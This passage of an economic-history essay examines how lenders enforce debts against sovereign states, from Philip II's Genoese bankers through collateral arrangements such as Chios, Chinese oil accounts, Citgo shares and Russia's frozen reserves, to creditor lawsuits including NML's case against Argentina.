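This is fairly good evidence for the model, because the city and the merchants were the same each time and the main difference was how much power the Germans had over their own side. The Norwegian embargo is weaker evidence. Norway depended on imported grain, and the German towns stationed ships in the Danish straits to stop smugglers, so a blockade helped cause the famine that made the Norwegians give in.

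### Philip II and the Genoese

Philip II of Spain was at war for almost his entire reign. Silver from the Americas provided as much as 40 per cent of his revenue in some years and almost nothing in others, but his armies needed constant pay. He covered the gaps with short-term loans, about two thirds of them from Genoese bankers. In *Lending to the Borrower from Hell*, Drelichman and Voth studied 438 of these contracts, signed between 1566 and 1600. The contracts totalled 83 million ducats, while the king's revenue averaged 6.6 million a year.

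Philip stopped paying his bankers four times. The defaults of 1557 and 1560 affected loans that German bankers had made to his father, Charles V, and short-term lending did not restart in earnest until 1566. The other two defaults are much better documented.

| | Default of 1575 | Default of 1596 |
|---|---|---|
| Loans affected | 14.6 million ducats | 7 million ducats |
| Time to a settlement | About two years | About a year |
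| Average haircut | 38 per cent | 20 per cent |

In 1575 bankers who held ordinary long-term royal bonds as security lost 30 per cent of what they were owed, and those with no security lost 58 per cent. The king paid them in new bonds backed by new taxes, and they lent him another 5 million ducats as part of the deal.

Between the default in September 1575 and the settlement in late 1577, nobody lent to Philip II, including the German and Spanish bankers outside the Genoese group. He had no other quick way of raising money. New long-term bonds needed the approval of the Cortes, the assembly of Castile's cities, and the Genoese handled most of the sales anyway. He could not rely on savings either, which a defaulter uses in place of new loans in Bulow and Rogoff's theorem. He had deposited 300,000 ducats with the banker Tomás de Marín in Milan in 1567, and Marín failed to return them.

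Lending to the king was profitable for the bankers despite his defaults. Drelichman and Voth (2011), in *Serial defaults, serial profits*, estimated the return on each loan from its contract and the later settlements. On average, the bankers earned 15.5 per cent a year, against 7.14 per cent on the king's long-term bonds. Even if he had repaid nothing after the defaults of 1575 and 1596, they would have earned about 7 per cent. Of the 60 families that put their own money at risk, only five lost money overall, and none was a major lender. These are estimates, because the contracts record what the king promised but not every payment he made. About a fifth of the contracts mention earlier obligations that he had not met on time, although he normally compensated the bankers for the delay.

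High returns gave the Genoese a reason to settle and start lending again. They also tempted each lender to do so early, while the others held out.

### Why no banker broke ranks

In 1576 the king's officials tried to arrange separate deals with two of the biggest lenders, Lorenzo Spinola and Nicolao de Grimaldo. They negotiated at length, offering better treatment of old debts in return for new loans, but reached no agreement. Drelichman and Voth think two things kept the bankers united.

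One reason the Genoese bankers stuck together was that they could hurt each other financially. About a third of the contracts had more than one lender, and 27 families linked by such joint loans provided 72 per cent of the money. They also held one another's collateral and collected one another's debts. In 1569, Lucián Centurión and Agustín Spinola lent the king 80,000 ducats, and half of the repayment was to come through six other Genoese bankers. If the Spinolas had made a private deal with the king, those six could have kept the money. Drelichman and Voth found that loans from a single family were, if anything, slightly larger than shared ones, so the bankers were probably not sharing loans simply because the sums were too big for one family.

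The other was the fear of being cheated in turn. The best evidence for it comes from outside the Genoese group, from the Fuggers, a German banking family from Augsburg. The king exempted them from the default because he needed them to move money to his army in Flanders. Their agent in Spain proposed lending to him as well. In September 1576 Hans Fugger wrote to his brother that the agent had to be stopped. He predicted that if the family lent, the Spaniards would "suck us dry" and add the Fuggers to the default as soon as the family refused a demand.

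Fugger's fear was reasonable because the king needed more than the family could lend. He would eventually have to go back to the Genoese, and once he settled with them, he would have little reason to repay the Fuggers. This is an example of Kletzer and Wright's "cheat the cheater" rule, which the Fuggers could follow without any loyalty to the Genoese. The Fuggers went on transferring money but made no new loans until 1580.

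The economist James Conklin gave another explanation of why Philip settled. He argued in 1998 that the Genoese forced the king to by refusing to transfer money to Flanders, which led his unpaid troops to mutiny and sack Antwerp in 1576. If so, the bankers had a way to punish Philip besides refusing to lend, as Bulow and Rogoff's theory requires. Drelichman and Voth reject Conklin's account. During the stoppage, an average of 1.25 million ducats a year still reached Flanders through other bankers and the crown's own shipments, compared with 1.1 million in the four years before. In August 1576 the mutineers were owed 123,000 écus, and Philip had sent 400,000 since May. Drelichman and Voth think the mutiny escalated because the governor had died in March and nobody loyal was in charge.

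The transfer figures make Conklin's account hard to defend, but it is less clear how much of the settlement was due to the lending boycott. The king's income from sales taxes rose from 1.1 million ducats in 1575 to 3.2 million in 1576, so he settled when he could afford to. Most likely the boycott gave him a reason to pay once he had the money.

### Stock exchanges and bondholder committees

A dozen banking families who intermarry and share loans can watch one another closely, but in the nineteenth century governments borrowed by selling bonds to thousands of investors who had never met. These investors needed somebody to act for them, and the stock exchange was well placed to do so because it controlled where they could resell their bonds.

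In 1827 Spain tried to list a new bond in London while it was still in default on its old ones. As Graf von Luckner and Horn recount, the London Stock Exchange responded with a general rule that its committee would not recognise any dealings in new bonds of a foreign government "that has not duly paid the dividend on former loans". An investor who didn't care about earlier bondholders could still buy such a bond, but he would have trouble selling it, so he had a reason to join the boycott anyway.

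The exchange could close the market but was not suited to negotiating. From 1868 British investors had a standing body, the Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, to negotiate with defaulting governments on behalf of all the holders. A government that wanted to sell new bonds in London had good reason to reach a settlement with it. But London's rules did not bind other financial centres, and a government could also look for a bank willing to lend to it directly.

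Bond investors still avoid defaulting governments for much longer than banks do. Graf von Luckner and Horn find that more than half of the governments that defaulted after 1970 had not issued a new international bond ten years later.

### The price of a large haircut

For a long time, researchers compared countries that had defaulted with countries that had not, and found that the defaulters paid little or no extra interest after about two years. Cruces and Trebesch (2011), in *Sovereign Defaults*, suspected that this comparison hid important differences, because it treated a short delay in payment the same as a near-total loss. They calculated the creditors' loss, or haircut, in all 180 debt restructurings between governments and foreign banks or bondholders from 1970 to 2010. The average haircut was 37 per cent, but half fell outside the range of 23 to 53 per cent.

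Countries that had imposed larger losses, or "haircuts", on their creditors had more trouble borrowing afterwards. After the restructuring, countries took an average of 2.3 years to regain access to foreign credit if the haircut was less than 30 per cent, and 6.1 years if it was larger. If it was above 60 per cent, a country was more likely than not to still be shut out ten years later. Larger haircuts were also followed by higher interest rates. Compared with no default, a 40 per cent haircut was associated with rates about 2.7 percentage points higher in the first year after the restructuring and about 1.3 points higher in the fourth and fifth years.

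These estimates of the years of exclusion are probably too high, because Cruces and Trebesch relied partly on the national debt totals that Graf von Luckner and Horn found misleading. But the link with the haircut seems real, since it also appears in Graf von Luckner and Horn's records.

Neither study shows that lenders were acting together. Suppose a lender thinks a country has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting each year. If he expects to lose 60 per cent in a default, rather than 40, he needs about one extra percentage point of interest to break even. A lender who cares only about his own money would therefore charge more after a large haircut, by roughly the amount that Cruces and Trebesch measured. They say they cannot tell whether the increase reflects punishment, damage to reputation or neither.

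Holding out probably doesn't get lenders a better settlement either. Graf von Luckner and colleagues find that over the past two centuries longer debt crises have ended in larger haircuts. Philip II's bankers likewise lost more after the two-year stoppage than after the shorter one. The most likely reason is that the worst-off borrowers take longest to settle, but the pattern gives lenders little encouragement to wait.

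### What breaks a boycott

The most common problem with a collective refusal to lend is that new lenders step in. The Genoese could keep outsiders away because they supplied most of the king's short-term credit, and everyone knew he would have to return to them. No group of private lenders has that position today. A country in default needs only a few willing banks out of many hundreds, and can usually find them. Once a borrower can permanently do without the lenders it cheated, it has no reason to cheat a new lender for their sake, so Hans Fugger's argument no longer applies.

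Free riders can undermine a boycott from within. If it succeeds, every lender benefits from the borrower's better behaviour, including one who kept lending, so each would prefer to leave the refusing to others. During the negotiations after the default of 1596, Ambrosio Spinola represented the other Genoese bankers while discussing a special deal for himself. He ended up with the same terms as they did, but he had evidently considered breaking with them. The Hansa could discipline Cologne because membership was worth more to the city than anything Bruges could offer, but it had no such hold over Kampen.

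A boycott also hurts those who take part in it, so they need to be able to do without the other side for longer than it can do without them. Around 1050 the ruler of Sicily charged a group of Jewish merchants, the Maghribi traders, a 10 per cent tariff instead of the 5 per cent that Islamic law prescribed. They responded by sending their goods to Tunisia, and he dropped the extra charge after a year. The banks that had lent heavily to Mexico and Argentina had no such alternative in the debt crisis of the 1980s. To keep these governments from stopping payment, the largest lenders lent them billions of dollars more, roughly matching the interest that was due. The governments were weaker than the banks' home countries in almost every respect, but the banks had already lent them too much to refuse new loans.

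## Collateral placed beyond the borrower's reach

The banks that lent to Mexico and Argentina had little choice but to lend more. A lender with collateral can take the asset and leave without any other lender's help. An ordinary mortgage works because a court will order a defaulting owner out of the house and send officers if he refuses to go. A king could mortgage a palace too, but his own guards could keep the lender out. Collateral binds a borrower with that kind of power only if it is held by someone the borrower cannot compel.

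Several states have put islands, oil revenue or refineries where they could not easily get them back, although Bulow and Rogoff thought states had very little to offer on these terms. In 1989 they called the assets that creditors could take after a sovereign default "generally negligible".

### Two ways to lose the asset

In the condition for keeping a promise, K stood for what the borrower would lose to seizure. Suppose the asset is worth V to the borrower. Write s for the chance that the borrower loses it after defaulting, and e for the chance that the borrower loses it even after paying in full, because the holder keeps it or somebody else takes it. Then

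K = V(s − e).

The borrower in the earlier example repaid 100 because default would have cost it 102: future dealings worth 72 and an asset worth 30. This assumed that the lender would seize the asset after a default and return it after payment. If the borrower sees a 1 in 10 chance that the asset will not come back even if it pays, K falls from 30 to 27. Default then costs only 99, so the borrower defaults. A 1 in 10 chance that the lender fails to seize the asset after a default would have the same effect.

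A government with an army can usually push s close to zero for anything inside its borders. Moving the asset abroad raises s, but it may also raise e, because the borrower then depends on the holder's honesty and on the host country's government.

### Hostages and the holder's temptation

The economist Oliver Williamson addressed the holder's side of this problem in a 1983 article on using hostages to support exchange. A hostage, in this sense, is something handed over because its loss would hurt the giver, whatever it is worth to the holder. Gold makes good collateral because the lender can sell it, but that may also tempt him to keep it, or to invent a breach that lets him do so. Williamson advised handing over something that the giver treasures and nobody else wants. He suggested that a king who loves his two daughters equally should offer the plain one, because her captor will be less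 tempted to keep her.

A hostage of this kind keeps e low, but the lender recovers no money from it. If a banker lends 100 against a king's family portraits and the king defaults, burning the portraits does not recover the 100. The king may therefore doubt that the banker would burn them, or may offer a small sum to get them back. Hostages are better suited to promises such as a truce, where the other side mainly wants to prevent a breach and no payment would make up for one. Lenders usually prefer collateral, and they can reduce the borrower's worry by returning it in stages as the debt shrinks, much as Schelling's donors split their gifts.

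### Genoa's lenders take an island and the taxes

In 1346 the republic of Genoa needed a fleet but could not pay for one. Private shipowners fitted out 29 galleys at their own expense, and the republic promised to repay them. The fleet captured the island of Chios from the Byzantine Empire. Genoa still had no money, so in 1347 it let the shipowners' association, the Maona, govern the island and collect its revenues until the republic paid its debt of about 200,000 Genoese pounds. Genoa kept formal sovereignty and the right to buy the island back, but it never managed to, and the Maona and its successors ran Chios until the Ottomans took it in 1566.

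Genoa was legally sovereign over Chios, but the lenders had the ships and were already on the island. Genoa had turned to them because it had no fleet, and it would have needed one to take Chios back without paying.

The republic's creditors went further at home. In 1407 Genoa began to merge its debts into a single body, the Casa di San Giorgio, which the creditors managed. The republic assigned taxes to the Casa, whose own officials collected them and paid the creditors from the proceeds. To default, Genoa would have had to drive out the tax collectors, whereas a treasury that pays interest itself can default simply by not paying.

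After Constantinople fell in 1453, Genoa could no longer defend its Black Sea colonies and handed them to the Casa, along with Corsica. The Casa appointed governors and paid garrisons, which made this body of lenders something close to a company-state almost 150 years before Elizabeth I chartered the East India Company. Machiavelli wrote in the 1520s that anyone who seized power in Genoa had to swear to respect the Casa's privileges, because it had its own money and arms and attacking it would certainly cause a revolt.

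The Casa's taxes were inside Genoa, so by the argument above they should have been easy to seize. Two things probably protected them. Many creditors came from the families that ran the republic, so a government that robbed the Casa would have been robbing its own supporters. The republic was also weak, and for long periods it was under French or Milanese lords. Genoa's record therefore gives little evidence about whether lenders could have kept hold of a strong king's taxes.

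Land is troublesome collateral because a lender who accepts a colony has to govern and defend it. The Casa di San Giorgio lost Caffa, its main Black Sea colony, to the Ottomans in 1475, and gave Corsica back to the Genoese republic in 1562 after years of expense and rebellion.

### Oil money in Chinese banks

Chinese state lenders have mostly avoided this trouble by asking for cash. Gelpern, Haddad and colleagues (2025), in *How China Collateralizes*, identified 620 secured loans that Chinese state-owned lenders made to governments and public bodies in 57 developing and emerging countries between 2000 and 2021. The loans came to $418 billion in 2021 prices, or 46 per cent of all such Chinese lending. Several presidents and prime ministers have warned that their countries would have to surrender ports or other strategic assets if they failed to pay China. But land and buildings back only 5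 per cent of the secured lending, while bank deposits back 84 per cent. (A loan can have more than one kind of collateral.)

In a typical arrangement, a government borrows from a Chinese bank to build roads. Its state oil company signs a long contract to sell oil to a Chinese state-owned buyer, which pays into an account in China, often at the lending bank. The bank can monitor deposits and limit withdrawals. It makes sure the loan instalments are paid first, may require a minimum balance, and releases the rest to the borrower. If the borrower misses a payment, the bank can usually take the money without going to court, because Chinese law lets it set the deposit against the debt.

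Other lenders rarely do this with governments. *How China Lends* (2021), by some of the same researchers, compared 100 Chinese loan contracts with 142 from 28 other lenders. Only three of the 142 provided for collateral.

The money in the account often comes from assets that the loan did not pay for. About 62 per cent of the secured lending relies on such assets, most often the country's main export, such as oil in Angola or cocoa in Ghana. An established oilfield earns money every month, whereas a new road may never earn any. A Chinese company financed roads in Ghana against expected income from refined bauxite, but that income did not materialise.

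The account secures only the money already in it. Suppose the oil buyer pays in 50 a month, the instalments are 10 a month and the minimum balance is 60. If the government breaks the sales contract and starts selling its oil to somebody else, the bank has only enough to cover six instalments. Among 14 mostly low-income commodity exporters, Gelpern and colleagues found that the balances averaged more than 20 per cent of a year's payments on all foreign public debt, or over ten weeks' worth. The Chinese loans are only part of that debt, so the balance would cover their instalments for longer.

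Lenders partly close the gap by using one account for many loans. Nearly half of the secured lending shares its collateral with other loans, and in some cases a single stream of export revenue has backed dozens of loans over fifteen or twenty years. A default on one of them puts the whole pool at risk. But the borrower cannot spend this money on anything else until it has repaid the last loan, and its other creditors cannot reach the money either.

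It is hard to tell how much these accounts improve repayment. Chinese lenders use collateral more in countries with weak institutions and poor credit, so secured loans might well go bad more often than unsecured ones even if the collateral works. The creditor in these cases is also stronger than the debtors, since no borrower in Africa or Latin America could force a bank in Beijing to release a deposit.

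A third state can interrupt the arrangement, however, if it can tell the buyers where to pay. Venezuela borrowed from the China Development Bank on similar terms from 2007. The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, now sets conditions on American firms that deal with Venezuela's state oil company. Under OFAC's *General License No. 52C*, these firms must pay what they owe the company, apart from local taxes and fees, into designated deposit funds or another account the Treasury chooses, so the money never reaches a lender's account in China.

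### The Citgo shares

The same company, PDVSA, had also pledged property in the United States. It owns Citgo, which runs three large American refineries, through subsidiaries. In 2016 PDVSA had $7.1 billion of bonds due the following year and offered to swap them for bonds maturing in 2020. To make the offer attractive, it pledged 50.1 per cent of Citgo's holding company. Failla (2025), the federal judge in the later lawsuit, records in *Petroleos De Venezuela S.A. et al v. MUFG Union Bank N.A* that the bondholders' agent keeps the share certificate in a vault in New York.

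The government in Caracas could not reach the vault, and for a time the pledge seems to have worked. Venezuela and PDVSA had stopped paying most of their other foreign bonds by the end of 2017, but PDVSA made every payment on these bonds through 2018 and continued paying into 2019.

The chance of seizure then fell sharply. In January 2019 the United States recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president, and he appointed new boards for PDVSA and its subsidiaries. American sanctions prohibited the sale of shares in Venezuelan state companies without a licence. In July 2018 OFAC had licensed the bondholders to take their collateral, but suspended that permission on 24 October 2019, and PDVSA defaulted three days later.

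The timing fits the formula, since a borrower loses much less by defaulting once its creditors cannot seize anything, but it does not prove that the suspension caused the default. Guaidó's side had inherited a debt it thought illegal. On 15 October the National Assembly, which backed him, had already declared the bonds unconstitutional because it had never approved them. His board also had little access to PDVSA's oil income, which Nicolás Maduro's government still controlled.

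The legal challenge lasted seven years. Failla upheld the bonds under New York law in 2020. In February 2024, New York's highest court ruled that she had to consider whether they were valid under Venezuela's constitution, as Cleary Gottlieb's *Southern District of New York Holds that PDVSA’s 2020 Bonds are Valid* recounts. Air Freight News' *Venezuela’s state oil company bonds collapse after court ruling* reported that the bonds fell by 17 cents on the dollar in two days and then slipped further, to about 72 cents. That was still remarkably high for bonds more than four years in default, and the fall indicates how much of the price depended on the pledge.

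In September 2025 Failla ruled that the bonds were also valid under Venezuelan law. She read the constitution as requiring the Assembly's approval only for contracts that the republic itself signed, and PDVSA, a state-owned company, was a separate party. A federal appeals court agreed on 27 October 2026. Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds* puts the defaulted debt at nearly $3 billion, and De La Cruz (2026), in *U.S. court of appeals confirms validity of PDVSA 2020 bonds*, confirms that the ruling covers the bonds secured on Citgo.

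The bondholders still could not sell the shares. Eight days after the ruling, OFAC's *General License No. 5AA* (2026) delayed their access again, until 18 December 2026. Meanwhile, creditors with no pledge were pursuing a court-ordered sale of Citgo's parent company.

Keeping the certificate in a vault protected it from Venezuela, but it did not protect the bondholders from the United States, which had legal power over both them and the agent and had its own reasons for deciding who should control Citgo. A lender who places collateral with a holder outside the borrower's power should also consider whether anyone else has power over that holder.

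### Russia's reserves

Within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies banned dealings with Russia's central bank. The ban immobilised about $300 billion, nearly half of the bank's reserves. Russia still owns the assets but cannot sell or move them. Most are at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks and governments and records who owns them.

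Russia had pledged none of this money to anyone. It also had one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals, and no Western government was willing to fight it over Ukraine. None of this protected the money held in Brussels, because reserves held abroad are entries in another institution's books.

Sovereign immunity did not help either, because it protects a central bank's money mainly against courts and private claimants, and the host government can still stop the bank from using it. Setty (2026), in *2nd Circ. Bars Terror Victims' Access To Afghan Bank Funds*, reports that an American appeals court left in place a ruling that keeps victims of terrorism from collecting $3.5 billion of Afghan central bank assets in New York. The Afghan central bank still cannot use the money, because the American government has blocked it.

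This changes one premise of Bulow and Rogoff's argument, that a defaulter can always save safely abroad. A state that plans to break an important promise now has to consider how the government of the country where it keeps its savings will react. An ordinary bond default would be much less likely than an invasion to provoke that government, so the argument probably still holds for most borrowers.

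The reserves failed to deter the invasion. Western governments had threatened severe sanctions without saying publicly that they would target the reserves, and Russia left about half of them within reach, which suggests that it thought the risk was small. A hostage can deter its owner only if the owner knows beforehand that it is one. The G7 group of rich democracies has since declared that the assets will stay immobilised until Russia pays for the damage it has done to Ukraine, which makes them a hostage after the event.

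For this purpose Williamson would have wanted assets worth a great deal to Russia and nothing to the governments holding them. Frozen reserves came close to that at first. But as Russia's bonds matured, cash built up at Euroclear and earned interest, which the EU decided did not belong to Russia. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and to use that interest for repayment.

The European Commission then proposed a much larger loan funded by the cash itself. Belgium objected, fearing it might one day have to repay Russia on its own. In December 2025 the EU made the immobilisation indefinite, so a single member state could no longer end it by vetoing the six-monthly renewal. EU leaders chose to raise €90 billion for Ukraine on the EU's own credit, but reserved the right to use the Russian assets to repay that loan.

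Each of these steps helped Ukraine but also gave Russia less reason to expect its money back if it complied. If Russia comes to believe that it will lose the reserves whatever it does, e equals s and K is zero. The assets could still compensate Ukraine, but they would no longer give Russia a reason to comply.

### Keeping assets out of reach

Critics of the immobilisation argue that it encourages other states to keep their wealth where nobody can seize it, leaving less to seize next time. Russia had already begun to do this after the Western sanctions of 2014. It cut its dollar holdings, and by January 2022 it held more than a third of its reserves in gold and Chinese yuan, which the sanctions could not reach.

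Others seem to have drawn the same conclusion to some extent. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold in each year from 2022 to 2024, about twice the yearly average of the previous decade, according to the World Gold Council. They also had other reasons to buy, including inflation. The move away from the dollar has been slow. Its share of the world's disclosed currency reserves fell from about 59 per cent at the end of 2021 to about 58 per cent three years later, according to the IMF.

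Keeping wealth out of reach has drawbacks, which may explain the slow pace. Gold in a vault at home earns no interest and is awkward to spend abroad quickly. A deposit in yuan earns interest, but it leaves its owner dependent on the Chinese government instead of the American one.

The objection applies much less to collateral that a borrower has chosen to pledge, because the borrower knows what it could lose and why, and gets a loan in return. Gelpern and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the contracts from 2022 to 2025 in an updated collection of Chinese loan contracts were still secured, so governments evidently kept pledging assets after they saw what happened to Russia. This is weak evidence of whether they would now pledge assets in New York or Brussels, since most of the accounts are in China, which took no part in the sanctions.

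A borrower that needs the money cannot easily act on the lesson. The borrower in the earlier example would have to go without the loan if it took its asset home. Russia had no such loan to lose. It earned far more from exports than it spent on imports, and it could put its savings wherever it liked.

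## Foreign courts and the assets they can seize

A lender who took no collateral has to find something to seize after the borrower defaults. Until the 1970s, sovereign immunity largely kept a state's foreign creditors out of court. They can now sue in New York or London and often win, but collecting is much harder.

### From absolute to restricted immunity

In the 1940s and 1950s state-owned companies did more and more business abroad, and private firms that dealt with them could not sue them. Western governments worried that this gave state companies, including Soviet ones, an unfair advantage. The United States and several European countries therefore began to grant states immunity only for what they did as rulers, not for what they did as traders. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 and the British State Immunity Act of 1978 wrote this distinction into law. The exception for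 trade does not cover treaties or wars, and an English court had long before refused, on similar grounds, to judge the East India Company's treaties.

*Sovereign defaults in court* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2018) traces how creditors then removed the remaining obstacles one by one. In 1985 an American appeals court ruled against Costa Rica over unpaid bank loans, although the US government pressed the winning side to settle on the terms other banks had accepted. In 1992 the US Supreme Court ruled in a case against Argentina that a government that issues bonds is engaging in commerce. An old rule still stopped people from buying a debt mainly to sue over it. Judges weakened this rule in the 1990s, and New York effectively abolished it in 2004 after hedge funds lobbied against it. A fund could now buy a defaulted bond for a fraction of its face value and sue for the whole amount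 plus interest.

### What investors pay for a waiver

More than 70 per cent of international government bonds are under New York law, and most of the rest are under English law. Governments accept these laws, and waive their immunity, because they cannot make an equally credible promise at home. A parliament can change the terms of bonds issued under its own country's law after investors have bought them. Greece did this in 2012, when it added a clause to its Greek-law bonds that let a majority of holders bind the rest, and used it to impose its 53.5 per cent write-down.

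Investors holding €6.4 billion of foreign-law bonds refused the write-down, and Greece paid them in full. This supports Bulow and Rogoff's point that the governing law matters. To an investor who saw a 10 per cent chance of this outcome, a foreign-law bond with a face value of 100 would have been worth about 5 more than a Greek-law one. In calm times the chance is smaller, and the difference in price should be too. Two 2016 studies cited by Schumacher and colleagues found that foreign-law bonds typically trade at higher prices than domestic bonds with weaker protection, so a government that waives its immunity can borrow more cheaply.

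### Winning a judgment and collecting on it

A waiver of immunity lets a creditor sue a state, but a second immunity protects the state's property from seizure. American courts let creditors seize a foreign state's property only if it is in the United States and the state uses it for commercial purposes. Britain, France and Germany have similar limits, and most of a state's property is in its own territory, where foreign courts cannot seize it.

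Creditors have tried to seize presidential aircraft, central bank money and Argentine dinosaur fossils on display in Europe. Courts eventually rejected most of these attempts, but the attempts can still do a lot of damage. In the Republic of Congo, creditors who held less than $500 million of debt disrupted the country's oil exports for years.

By 2012 creditors had won several billion dollars in American courts over Argentina's 2001 default but, PortNews reported, had been unable to collect most of it. One of them was NML Capital, which belongs to the American hedge fund Elliott Management. On 2 October 2012 NML had a Ghanaian court detain the *ARA Libertad*, an Argentine navy training ship visiting the port of Tema. A judge in Accra held that Argentina had waived its immunity when it issued the bonds. According to Fox Business' *Ghana court rules Argentine naval ship seizure was legal*,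 NML wanted a deposit of at least $20 million before it would let the ship go.

The ship was a hostage in Williamson's sense, because it meant far more to Argentina than to any buyer. Argentina called the detention an offence to a national symbol and demanded that Ghana salute its flag, but it did not pay. On 7 November port officials tried to board the ship and move it to another berth, and a week later Argentina took the dispute to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg. The tribunal's order, *The “ARA Libertad” Case* (2012), required Ghana to release the ship at once and without conditions. The judges reasoned that a warship is immune even in a foreign port, and that stopping one by force may endanger relations between states.

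The ship left a few days later. In June 2013 Ghana's Supreme Court ruled that the country's courts should not seize foreign military property again, because doing so could lead to armed conflict. The judges also noted that the ship had sailed in breach of the lower court's orders and that nobody had tried to stop it (MercoPress 2013). Ghana had the power to hold the ship, which was in its own harbour, but doing so would have meant risking a clash with the Argentine navy for the benefit of a hedge fund.

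### How NML blocked Argentina's payments

NML's other strategy did not require seizing anything. In 2005 and 2010 Argentina had offered to swap its defaulted bonds for new ones worth much less, and the holders of more than 90 per cent of the debt accepted. Argentina paid interest on the new bonds but paid nothing to the holdouts, the investors who had refused. Every year it renewed what it called a temporary moratorium on their bonds.

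The old bonds contained an equal-treatment (*pari passu*) clause, in which Argentina promised to rank its obligation to pay them at least equally with its other foreign debt. Such clauses are standard, but lawyers disagree about what they mean for a state, which nobody can liquidate. In 2000 Elliott had already persuaded courts that this kind of clause barred Peru from paying its other bondholders without paying Elliott too. Peru's payments were blocked in New York and Brussels, and it gave Elliott about $58 million just before it would have defaulted on all its restructured bonds.

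In December 2011 Thomas Griesa, a federal judge in New York, ruled that Argentina had broken the clause. In February 2012 he forbade it to pay the new bondholders any share of the interest due to them unless it paid the plaintiffs the same share of what it owed them. Because the default had made the old bonds payable all at once, one full interest payment on the new bonds would oblige Argentina to pay the plaintiffs everything they were owed, about $1.33 billion.

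Argentina objected that this violated its immunity, but the appeals court disagreed in October 2012 (Justia, *NML Capital, Ltd. v. The Republic of Argentina*, 2012). The order did not take any Argentine property. Argentina could spend its money on anything else, or pay neither group of bondholders, and still comply.

Griesa could not compel Argentina's president and ministers, who were in Buenos Aires, to do anything. However, the money had to pass through Bank of New York Mellon, the trustee for the new bondholders, and his order covered everyone involved in "preparing, processing, or facilitating" the payments. The bank had its headquarters and licence in New York, so it could not ignore a New York judge.

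The appeals court upheld the final version of the order in August 2013 but suspended it while Argentina asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The Supreme Court refused in June 2014. Argentina still sent Bank of New York Mellon the interest due at the end of that month, but the order barred the bank from passing it on to bondholders. When the 30-day grace period ended in July, Argentina was in default on bonds that it was able and willing to pay.

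Argentina still did not pay NML. The government said that another clause, in force until the end of 2014, might entitle the new bondholders to any better offer it made to the holdouts. Griesa held Argentina in contempt of court in September 2014, but the government did not change course, and it still did not settle after the clause expired. In early 2015 it tried to sell $2 billion of bonds under Argentine law to investors outside the United States. The sale collapsed after Griesa ordered the two banks running it, Deutsche Bank and JP Morgan, to appear before him.

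Mauricio Macri became president in December 2015 and wanted to borrow abroad. His government settled with the main holdouts in the spring of 2016 for more than $10 billion. Within weeks it sold $16.5 billion of bonds, Argentina's first international issue since the 2001 default.

Griesa's court order, like the Hansa's threats to its members, stopped anyone within reach from dealing with the defaulter until it had made amends. Griesa did not have to persuade the banks that the boycott was in their interest. The cost fell partly on the new bondholders, who had accepted heavy losses in 2005 and 2010 and then went unpaid because of Argentina's dispute with other creditors.

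Even so, the order alone did not make Argentina pay. The country borrowed at home and held out for almost two years after the Supreme Court's refusal, then gave in once it had a government that wanted foreign credit. Griesa's order made v, the value of future dealings, depend on paying the holdouts. A borrower that no longer needs New York's banks, either to borrow or to pay other creditors, has much less to fear from such an order.

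The appeals judges also ruled narrowly. According to Morgan Lewis' *Second Circuit Rules Against Argentina, Grants Stay for Certiorari Petition*, they found that Argentina's extraordinary conduct had broken this particular clause, but did not decide what every such clause means.

### The record of creditor lawsuits

Argentina's case was unusually long, but Schumacher and colleagues show that it was part of a trend. They read more than 10,000 pages of court records and identified 158 disputes that creditors began against 34 defaulting states between 1976 and 2010. Creditors filed 130 in the United States and 23 in Britain, and took the other five to arbitration. The researchers left out small private investors and counted all of one creditor's suits against the same state as a single dispute. Argentina accounts for 50 of the 158.

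In the 1980s creditors sued in about 5 per cent of debt restructurings, but after 2000 the share rose to between 30 and 50 per cent. Disputes lasted an average of 7.8 years in the 2000s, up from 4.6 in the 1990s. Hedge funds that specialise in distressed debt started about two thirds of the cases after 2000. These funds tried to seize assets in 56 per cent of their cases, compared with 28 per cent for other creditors.

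Very few disputes ended with a court collecting the debt. Court records show full payment in only 10 cases, and judges dismissed only 14. The two sides settled 85 out of court, usually on secret terms, and the rest were still pending or had no known outcome. Where the terms are known, the creditors typically got more than those who had accepted the original offer, though some got nothing.

Lawsuits also coincided with a collapse in foreign borrowing. The figures below cover developing and emerging countries from 1980 to 2010, and each observation is one country in one year.

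| Situation | Observations | Share in which the government sold a bond abroad |
|---|---|---|
| No current or recent default | 3,220 | 14.2 per cent |
| Up to three years after a restructuring, with no lawsuit | 191 | 17.8 per cent |
| Lawsuit pending | 249 | 4.8 per cent |
| Creditor trying to seize assets | 140 | 1.4 per cent |

*What Explains Sovereign Debt Litigation?* (Schumacher, Trebesch and Enderlein, 2015) found that creditors sue more often after large haircuts. Lawsuits may therefore just accompany the worst defaults, which would deter lenders even if nobody sued. To account for this, the later study controls for default itself, the size of the haircut, credit ratings and the state of the economy. With these controls, an attempt to seize assets is still associated with a fall of about 24 percentage points in the chance that the government borrows abroad in a given year, through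 bonds or loans.

Two other checks support the same conclusion. Private companies in the same countries borrowed abroad about as often as before, so investors had not lost faith in the country as a whole. The governments themselves turned to lenders at home, which suggests that they still needed money. Lenders may still have distrusted the particular government that creditors were suing, but some cases show the threat of seizure directly. In 1997 Panama had a bond sale ready when Elliott won judgments against it over $28.8 million of old debt. The buyers' money would have passed through New York, where Elliott could try to seize it. Panama paid Elliott a reported $71 million.

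This seems to conflict with Graf von Luckner and Horn's finding that most defaulters borrow again within a year. However, they counted loans from any private foreign lender to any public borrower, including state-owned companies, while Schumacher and colleagues counted only central governments' bonds and large syndicated loans. A bank's direct loan to a distant government is also harder for a creditor to intercept than a bond sale in New York. Litigation probably closes the largest and cheapest source of foreign credit but leaves some others open.

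The threat of a lawsuit may also prevent defaults. Until mid-2017 Venezuela paid its bondholders in full and on time, even though its people lacked food and medicine and it had defaulted on most other creditors. According to press reports, it did so mainly because the government feared that bondholders would seize its oil shipments and property abroad through the courts.

### The YPF judgment

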